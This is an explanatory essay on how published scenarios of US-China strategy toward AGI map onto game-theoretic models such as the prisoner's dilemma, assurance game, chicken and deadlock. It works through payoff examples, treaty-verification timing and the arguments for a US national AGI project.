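# Published scenarios of great-power strategy on the path to AGI and the games they assume

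## The scenarios and the games they can be read as

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most economically and militarily important thinking work as well as people can. Since 2024, researchers, think tanks and former employees of AI companies have published detailed accounts of how the United States and China might behave as AGI approaches. Some describe a race. Others argue that the US government should run its own AGI project, that rival states should hold each other back with threats of sabotage, or that everyone should stop building it. Researchers have also run wargames, in which people play the part of a government and their decisions are recorded.

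The scenarios differ on the technology, on China and on how dangerous AI is. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how states rank a few outcomes: both race, both hold back, or one races alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, has names for the common rankings. The names are useful because the remedy depends on the game, and a treaty that would work in one would collapse in another.

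### Terms

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or a military. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each use their own definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but their editors found that most of these definitions include performance at or above the human level, over a general range of tasks, with some autonomy.

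Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks. It matters here because AGI may not stay at the human level for long. AI systems that do AI research speed up the development of their successors, which could cause a rapid rise in capability called an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) measures the speed-up with a multiplier. At 1.5, a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI's help. At 100, research that would otherwise hit its natural limits in five to ten years would hit them in 18 to 37 days, so a lead of a few months could be enormous.

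Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. *AI 2027* puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, nearly seventy times as many as GPT-3. Better algorithms account for roughly half of AI progress and more compute for the rest. Algorithms are easy to hide, but a state can count a rival's large data centres, restrict its supply of chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

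A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. It is far more than a first-mover advantage, which is whatever the first state to reach AGI gains over the second, such as new markets or influence over standards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI conferred no decisive advantage, so the case for racing depends heavily on the assumption that it would. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would, because he expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring invasion even by a state far ahead in AI. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A government that fears a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike isn't technically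 feasible.

### Forecasts, recommendations and wargames

*AI 2027* is a forecast told as a story. It follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival month by month, then splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown.

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the best-developed argument for a national project, meaning a government-led programme to reach AGI first. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind such a race also imply that it would be self-defeating.

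*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals respond to a bid for AI dominance with sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the United States resilient enough that it does not have to win an all-out race.

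Treaty proposals form another family. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates an international halt and compares it with a US national project, light regulation and a standoff under threat of sabotage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, describes a slowdown that the US and China agree on.

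Wargames on the subject go back at least to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024). The American research organisation RAND has the largest programme, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Two Moonshots scenario covers six runs in which players advised a US president about a Chinese crash programme. The *Infinite Potential* report on the Robot Insurgency scenario (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs.

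These works need different tests, because some predict and others advise. *AI 2027* says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and aims for predictive accuracy. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AGI, with their median estimates somewhat later. *AI 2040* describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its story, the two governments push superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040.

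A forecast fails if governments would probably do something else. A plan can still be sound in that case if governments could take each step and neither would then gain by reversing it. But plans also contain forecasts. The case for *AI 2040* depends partly on the claim that superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030. *Superintelligence Strategy* flatly predicts that states will act to disable threatening AI projects, and the advice based on that prediction fails if they would not.

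Rich Girven describes RAND's wargames as a growing body of empirical evidence on how people reason when technology advances faster than their understanding of it. But the players stand in for a government, so their choices are only indirect evidence of what a real one would do.

### Four games

Suppose the United States and China can each race (speed up at the expense of safety) or restrain (hold back). Each state ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the United States' ranking and the second is China's. The numbers show only the order of preference, so a 4 is not twice as good as a 2. Stable outcomes are in bold. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, written for students of international relations, presents the first three games this way.

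**Prisoner's dilemma.** Each state ranks racing alone first, then mutual restraint, then mutual racing, then restraining alone.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | **2, 2** |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore its dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by showing restraint. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

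Promises do little in this game, because each side would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own. Enforcement helps, with inspectors to catch cheating and penalties that outweigh the gain from it. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, adds that cooperation becomes more likely as each side has less to gain from exploiting the other and less to lose from being exploited.

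Repetition can also help deter cheating, since a state that cheats today may lose its partner's cooperation tomorrow. But Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, says this requires payoffs to stay much the same from one round to the next. A surprise attack breaks that condition because it changes the payoffs in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as a similar one-time event.

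In an **assurance game**, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each state ranks mutual restraint first, then racing alone, then mutual racing, and restraining alone last.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | **4, 4** | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |

Here neither state has a dominant strategy. The United States does best to restrain if it expects restraint and to race if it expects racing, so there are two equilibria. W. W. Norton illustrates the problem with two armies camped on a shared border. Neither state plans to attack, and both would like to pull back and remove the risk of an accident, but neither wants to be the only one to withdraw. Reassurance is the remedy. If each side can see that the other is holding back, it has no reason to cheat and the agreement needs no penalties, at least in principle. (The two middle ranks can change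 places without affecting any of this.)

**Chicken.** Each state ranks racing alone first, then mutual restraint, then restraining alone, then mutual racing.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | **2, 4** |
| **US races** | **4, 2** | 1, 1 |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. It ranks the outcomes as the prisoner's dilemma does, except that the worst outcome is now for both sides to race, rather than to give way while the rival races. A state that is sure its rival will race therefore prefers to give way. The advantage goes to whoever seems readier to crash, so both sides have a reason to look reckless. Oye notes that repeated play can make matters worse, as each driver refuses to swerve now to build a reputation for later. The players need a credible way to yield,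 such as stepping back together, that avoids the collision without inviting further demands.

**Deadlock.** Each state ranks racing alone first, then mutual racing, then mutual restraint, then restraining alone.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | **3, 3** |

In deadlock, racing is again the dominant strategy, but neither state regrets the result. Neither wants a deal, so there is nothing to negotiate or for inspectors to verify. One state with this preference is enough to rule out a mutually useful agreement. Oye advises analysts who see a conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why two states failed to reach a bargain. The advice comes from Wagner (1983), who argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually poor models of world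 politics. The opposite extreme is harmony, where each state would show restraint whatever the other did, so no treaty is necessary.

### Finding the game in a text

Most published AGI scenarios don't name a game. Among the exceptions, Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, and Root (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. For most of the others, the label is an interpretation that the text has to support. The claim that advocates of racing assume a prisoner's dilemma is also an interpretation. Katzke and Futerman say only that these advocates "might be implicitly relying" on one.

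A scenario's plot alone rarely shows which game the states are playing. Mutual racing is stable in the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and deadlock, so a story in which both states race fits all three. To tell them apart, one has to know what each state would have done had the other acted differently. In an assurance game, a state would not race if it knew that its rival had stopped, whereas in chicken it would not race if it knew that its rival would never stop. A state that would race in both cases is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would welcome an enforceable deal for both to stop, and in deadlock if it would not.

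A scenario can rank all the possible outcomes in ordinary prose, without numbers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from strategic situations, includes one in which a government is weighing limits on autonomous weapons. Its best outcome would be to accelerate alone, and by far its worst would be to limit itself alone. Mutual limits would leave it in a solid position, while mutual acceleration would mean a dangerous arms race. This ranking makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Scenario writers rarely give the full ranking, and often describe at length how terrible it would be to lose without saying whether winning would be better than a mutual halt.

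The ranking also depends on who the players are. Most of these works treat the United States and China as single players, but in their wargames Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw races between companies, between state-backed companies, and between states. In *AI 2027* the leading American company races its domestic competitors as well as China, and a treaty between governments would not by itself end the domestic race.

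A game in which states can only race or restrain is a simplification, and it may mislead if the scenario also allows a state to steal a rival's model or sabotage its data centres. In Root's model, the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

A state's ability to observe its rival matters most when its restraint depends on what the rival does. Oye notes that reciprocity works only if governments can tell cooperation from cheating. Hidden projects and vague definitions of restraint make that hard. Sarah Kreps, in her essay for Kreps and colleagues, sees the long period of ambiguity before AGI as the main danger, because rivals will misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. In an assurance game, a misjudgement is enough to start a race that neither side wanted.

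Finally, a game needs an end point. Abraham and colleagues end theirs when AGI arrives. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, instead describes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The choices differ from phase to phase, so the label that fits the start of a scenario may be wrong later.

### One belief, three games

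In an invented scenario, Norland and Estmark are the only states with enough compute to build AGI. Each government must choose this year whether to race or show restraint, and neither can see inside the other's laboratories. The contest ends when one of them has AGI. Both governments value winning at 10 and losing to the rival at −6. If neither races, things stay as they are, which both value at 0. Both value losing control of an AI system at −40, whoever built it.

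That answers every question except how the states rank the outcomes, which depends on the probability *p* they assign to a rushed system escaping control. If one state races alone, its expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, and the expected payoff of the state that holds back is −6(1 − *p*) − 40*p*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 2(1 − *p*) − 40*p*.

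| Value to Norland | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland races alone | 9.5 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1.6 | −2.2 | −10.6 |
| Estmark races alone | −6.3 | −9.4 | −16.2 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

The columns differ only in what ministers believe about the technology. The game changes from deadlock to the prisoner's dilemma at just under 5%, and from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game at 20%. The calculations follow *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. It points out that the 20% threshold depends only on how bad loss of control is compared with how good winning is, and not on how much a state dreads losing.

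That dread still matters because it raises the trust that restraint requires. At *p* = 30%, Norland should show restraint only if it thinks Estmark is at least 53% likely to do the same. At *p* = 50%, 21% is enough. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the worse mutual racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence a state needs in its rival.

Chicken never appears in the table because, in the example, two racers are no more dangerous than one. Norland gains nothing by giving way to a state that will race regardless, since Norland bears the shared danger either way. If mutual racing also risked war, an expected loss of more than 7.2 from that risk would make mutual racing the worst outcome at *p* = 10%, and the prisoner's dilemma would become chicken.

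The two states may hold different beliefs, and one may start ahead of the other. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which the leading state, confident of its position and afraid of catastrophe, prefers to pause, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. None of the four symmetric tables fits that case. Reassuring the laggard would not help, because it would race even if it were sure the leader had stopped.

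## When an AGI race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is not

A state that races towards AGI improves its chance of getting there first but exposes everyone, including itself, to more danger. The game it is playing depends largely on which effect is bigger. Abraham and colleagues compare the two effects in a model with four numbers, simple enough to work through by hand.

### The RAND model

Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or to restrain, meaning to develop AI at a baseline pace. Exactly one of them then develops AGI.

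The winner receives the first-mover payoff *A*. The other country receives the second-mover payoff *B* from adopting AGI after its rival has developed it. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the country that holds back still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose *c*, which represents a shared danger such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or conflict between great powers.

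The table shows what the United States can expect in each case, using the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3.

| United States | China | Expected US payoff | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Restrains | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 46 |
| Restrains | Restrains | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| Races | Races | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 30 |
| Restrains | Races | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 14 |

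Suppose China restrains. By racing, the United States raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, an increase of 0.5 − *x*. Winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing, so the gain from racing is

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

which is 0.2 × 80 = 16 in the example. But racing also creates the shared danger, so the United States comes out ahead only if *g* is greater than *c*.

Now suppose China races. If the United States races too, its chance of winning rises from *x* to 0.5, which is again worth *g*. This time, racing does not increase the danger, because China's choice has already created it.

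Racing is therefore always the best reply to racing, so the type of game depends on the best reply to restraint. When *g* exceeds *c*, racing is also the best reply to restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* = 10, both countries race and get 50, although each would get 60 if both showed restraint. When *c* exceeds *g*, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With *c* = 30, a country that expects the other to show restraint gets 60 by doing the same and only 46 by racing. The prisoner's dilemma is thus only one of the two main cases in the RAND report, despite the report's title.

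The game a state faces can change even if the danger stays the same. With *c* = 10, raising the second-mover payoff from 20 to 60 cuts *g* to 8 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If nuclear weapons would still protect the loser from invasion, as James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, coming second is less terrible and a state gains less by racing.

*Against racing to AGI* takes a similar approach, using rankings instead of formulas. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 0. Citing catastrophic risk, it lowers mutual racing to 1, which leaves racing strictly dominant. It then lowers racing alone to 3, the same as mutual restraint, citing doubts about a decisive strategic advantage. Only this second change stops racing from being strictly dominant. In the RAND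 model, catastrophic risk could have that effect by itself, because a side that races alone also creates the risk.

### When the rival is already racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states deciding when to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first takes most or all of the prize, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Once its rival is racing, a state faces the same expected harm from catastrophe whether it goes first or second, so that harm doesn't affect its choice between the two.

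Suppose deployment costs 10, has an 80% chance of being safe, and leaves nothing for the second mover. Under Tan's formulas, going first is then better than going second if AGI is worth more than 12.5, however bad a catastrophe would be. But if a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where states rationally deploy at an expected loss. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 400, the top of the range moves to 112.5 while the bottom stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring any state from deploying.

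This is consistent with the RAND result, because Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, which confines the analysis to the last two rows of the table. In those rows, racing is better by 16 whether *c* is 10 or 30. Tan also warns that a danger large enough to keep two states from starting a race won't make either of them drop out alone once it has begun.

### How much trust restraint requires

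Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how much a country in an assurance game has to trust its rival, but the answer follows from their payoffs. Let *q* be the probability, in Washington's view, that China will restrain. If China does, restraint leaves the United States better off by *c* − *g*. If China races, restraint leaves it worse off by *g*. Restraint is the better bet when

*q*(*c* − *g*) > (1 − *q*)*g*, which simplifies to *q* > *g*/*c*.

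With *g* = 16 and *c* = 30, the United States should show restraint if it thinks China is more than about 53% likely to do the same. At *c* = 100 the threshold is 16%. At *c* = 17 it is 94%, so the game is formally an assurance game but would be almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. At *c* = 10 the formula gives 160%, so no amount of trust is enough. Katzke and Futerman's case against racing, which treats it as a trust dilemma, therefore requires the danger to be well above *g*, not just slightly above it.

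The formula assumes that China's choice doesn't depend on America's. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this, arguing that when one state races, it convinces its opponent that it must race too. Suppose China is 50% likely to restrain if the United States does, but only 20% likely if the United States races. With *c* = 30, restraint is then worth 37 and racing 33.2, so restraint is the better choice even though 50% is below the formula's threshold.

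Rivals that can watch each other may not need trust to stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two rivals that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop for good. Each profits from being ahead, and the risk of disaster lasts as long as either continues. The rivals are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to states. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race always ends by a definite point. A rival that stops at that point knows the other will see this and prefer to stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium.

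Fudenberg and Koh then add the fear that the rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, two rational rivals may either stop together or race forever, and both outcomes are stable. When trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a side that can quickly see its rival stop loses less by racing until then. In one example, each side thinks the other is only about 8% likely to be rational. As detection gets faster, the equilibrium in which both stop together disappears. Detection must then become about four times faster before either side would stop first. The result depends on the chosen numbers and on the assumption that stopping is irreversible, whereas a treaty pause could be reversed. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a little more transparency is always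 better than none.

### When two racers are more dangerous than one

Chicken cannot arise in the RAND model as long as *A* exceeds *B*, *x* is below one half and *c* is positive. In chicken, a country facing a racer does better by giving way than by racing, but under these conditions giving way always leaves it worse off by *g*.

Abraham and colleagues mistakenly suggest in an appendix that chicken would be possible if the restrained side were more likely to win and the second mover received more than the first. Both factors in *g* would then be negative, so their product would still be positive. Chicken needs *c* < *g* < 0, so racing would have to bring a shared benefit, which they rightly call implausible.

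But the model assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change the game. Let *d* be the extra loss each country suffers when both race. It might come from a greater risk of war, as in the Norland example, or from two rushed systems that could escape control. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* counts only the winner's AI in its main model, but notes that restraint could become the only equilibrium if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster.

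With the extra cost, the payoff from mutual racing is 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* − *d*. Racing is still the best reply to restraint when *g* exceeds *c*, but it is the best reply to racing only when *g* exceeds *d*. These two conditions give four possible games. Like the trust threshold, this classification follows from the RAND report's payoffs but does not appear in the report. In every row below, *g* is 16.

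| *c* | *d* | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 0 | 46 | 60 | 30 | 14 | Assurance game |
| 10 | 20 | 66 | 60 | 30 | 34 | Chicken |
| 30 | 20 | 46 | 60 | 10 | 14 | Harmony (restraint is dominant) |

Deadlock is missing because mutual restraint always beats mutual racing, by *c* + *d*.

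In chicken, the surer the United States is that China will hold back, the more tempting it is to race. With *c* = 10 and *d* = 20, the United States should restrain itself only if it thinks China is less than 40% likely to hold back. A promise of restraint could therefore provoke a race in chicken, even though it would make racing less tempting in an assurance game.

A warning about AI can therefore have different effects depending on which danger it describes. Evidence that any rushed project is dangerous raises *c* and moves a prisoner's dilemma towards an assurance game, while evidence that the danger comes mainly from two projects rushing at once raises *d* and moves the dilemma towards chicken.

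An AGI race can still be a prisoner's dilemma, rather than a game of chicken, when a second racer adds to the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. The payoffs are 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a contested race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma because a country whose rival advances still does better by joining the race. It recovers an even share of control over the future, which here outweighs the added risk.

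Under Gan's formulas, the game would become chicken if the risk from mutual racing rose above about 53%. This would seriously weaken a treaty, because a country that caught the other cheating would do better to keep waiting than to resume its own programme, so its threat to resume would not be credible.

### Choosing again until AGI arrives

Governments can revise their AI policies as they go. Root models the path to AGI as a series of different games, while Abraham and colleagues use a simpler model in which one game repeats until AGI arrives.

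In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive. (In the Norland example, *p* was the risk of losing control.) When it does not arrive, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each country gets *R* if both restrain and *W* if both race, and a country that races alone gets *T*. Abraham and colleagues call these returns *C*, *D* and *F* respectively.

If everyone knew which round would be the last, repetition would not help in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would race in the last round, so neither would have a reason to restrain in the round before, and so on back to the start. With no known last round, they can use a "grim trigger": both restrain until one of them races, and after that both race for good. This deters cheating if

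*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*R* − *W*) > (1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(*T* − *W*).

The left side is what a player that cheats loses by starting a permanent race, which brings on the shared danger and ends the interim returns from mutual restraint. The right side is the short-term reward for cheating, which is a better chance of winning if AGI arrives this round and a one-off gain if it doesn't.

Without the interim returns, the condition becomes *c* > (1 − *p*)*g*. With *c* = 10 and *g* = 16, restraint holds if AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving in the round when a country cheats. So repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided there is time to respond to cheating.

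But a player that cheats and wins in the same round is never punished. If the chance that AGI arrives in that round is 80%, cheating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 50 = 62.8, compared with 60 for continued restraint. A round represents the time a rival needs to notice the cheating and catch up, and an intelligence explosion could fit most of the remaining progress into that time. The model also assumes that racing doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. If it does, as seems likely, the punishment is even weaker.

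In Gan's model, the time to respond to cheating can shrink even while both sides comply with a pause. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, it needs 5.7 months.

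In Gan's example, about a 32% chance of catching cheating in time is enough to deter it, though a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Maintaining that chance becomes more expensive as the window for catching cheating shortens, and after 18.9 months the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperation. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. These dates come from illustrative inputs and don't forecast how long a real treaty would last.

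Interim returns matter more the further away AGI is. Abraham and colleagues point out that when *p* is close to 1, restraint is stable as long as *R* exceeds *W*, that is, when both countries earn more from careful development than from a race. They could if haste caused accidents or frightened off customers. But faster development might instead bring both countries better products and more revenue. With *R* = 5, *W* = 6, *T* = 8 and *p* = 0.9, the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 3.4, so restraint is unstable even though AGI is probably many rounds away.

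### The assumptions that matter most

The RAND model treats the two countries as identical, and if either races, everyone is in danger whoever wins. Roussel and colleagues let one country start ahead, and in their model the danger depends on whether the winner raced. A state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe, but one that pauses and still wins is safe even if its rival raced.

By the thresholds that Roussel and colleagues derive, two equal states are in an assurance game if the contest is winner-takes-all, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and a loss of control is 2.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state instead has a lead that would win it 88% of contests in which both made the same choice, it prefers to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard prefers to race even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12%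 to 38%. A mutual pause is therefore no longer stable, even though the danger is the same.

Shared beliefs are just as important. Suppose Washington puts *c* at 30 and Beijing puts it at 10. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington, knowing this, will race too. Mutual restraint requires both governments to be worried enough, so persuading the more worried one achieves nothing. Doubt about the other side's beliefs can have the same effect. If both put *c* at 30 but Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing puts it at 10, Washington will see at most a 50% chance of Beijing holding back, which is less than the 53% Washington needs to hold back itself.

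Tan describes a further problem that arises when each side thinks its own AI would be safer. The expected loss from a catastrophe then no longer cancels out and becomes a reason to go first. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe means a loss of 100, suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. Deploying first is then worth an extra 10 to that state, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would want to go first even if AGI had no economic value. Two governments can both reason this way, although at least one must be wrong about whose system is safer.

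In the RAND model, exactly one country always gets AGI, so restraint means developing it more carefully. A state that restrains may still come second, so the size of *B* affects which game the states are in. In the Norland example, nobody builds AGI if both sides pause, so the dread of losing did not affect the 20% threshold.

A permanent halt would also give up the benefits of AGI. If a payoff of zero represents a world without AGI, both countries in the RAND example would prefer even a mutual race to a halt as long as *c* was below 60. The model supports cooperating to go slowly, but a ban would need further argument.

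Finally, Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies go. Roussel and colleagues note that policy comes out of "nested games" among domestic players, such as parties that want to win the next election. Companies also have their own preferences. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." His answer fits an assurance game but is only weak evidence of one, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also favour a pause that bound everybody.

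A government that cannot fully control its companies is harder to trust, even if it is sincere. Suppose Washington is 80% sure that Beijing intends to show restraint, but thinks there is only a 60% chance that Chinese companies would obey. The chance of actual restraint is then 48%, and with *c* = 30 the United States should race.

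## The argument for a United States national AGI project

A government that cannot control its AI companies may take over their most important work. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will do this and argues that it is the only sane option. His argument has five premises: superintelligence is near, it will give its owner a decisive military advantage, China will build or steal it, private companies can't protect it, and only a government can secure a lead large enough to be safe.

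### The five premises

Aschenbrenner expected AI agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028, with an intelligence explosion under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that this timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But the argument depends on the government acting before the intelligence explosion, while there is still a lead to protect, rather than on exact dates.

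*The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the essays in the series, supports the military premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. If superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks it could even allow a disarming strike on a nuclear power, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy doesn't rebut Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence.

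Aschenbrenner argues that China could reach superintelligence by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. He estimates that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which a determined state could afford. The largest training clusters may need 100 gigawatts of power, and in a decade China has added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Better algorithms could give the United States the equivalent of a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but only if they stay secret. Aschenbrenner disagrees with critics who say stolen methods are useless without practical know-how. He argues that Chinese developers already know how to train large models, and that someone could explain the missing recipe in an hour-long call. Theft of a finished model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) would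 be even worse, because China could use the copy to start its own intelligence explosion.

The security premise has the widest support. *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, criticizes AI companies for comparing their security with that of ordinary startups. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

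But government help may not be enough. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a national project would itself be hard to secure, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that protecting the weights would take unprecedented security. Algorithms are even harder to protect. A RAND report on the problem points out that a developer can keep weights in one place, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

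The last premise is that the government, rather than a private company, should be in command. *IV. The Project* argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that startups are not equipped to make life-or-death safety decisions on ambiguous evidence. Aschenbrenner imagines something closer to defence contracting than to soldiers taking over the labs. The leading companies would merge "voluntarily" into a joint venture with the government, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Allies would join under a pact like the 1943 Quebec Agreement, through which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb.

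### The Commission and the entente

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. The report defines AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. The Commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating to give the project national priority for supplies. Neither measure addresses safety or how the race should end.

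When asked about the danger of losing control of AGI in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks to confront, but preferred the American government to have the technology rather than the Chinese government. His answer compares only an American win with a Chinese win. An American government would rank those two outcomes the same way in a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game, chicken or deadlock, so the comparison doesn't show that racing is better than mutual restraint. His answer also assumes that whoever builds AGI will control it.

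Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a multinational version called the entente. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, restrict its adversaries' access to chips and gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the bargain. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep their advantage.

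The MIT physicist Max Tegmark criticized this plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas in a "suicide race" both sides lose massively if either reaches the goal. Tegmark thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. Tegmark (2024) made the same criticism of the Commission's proposal the day after it came out.

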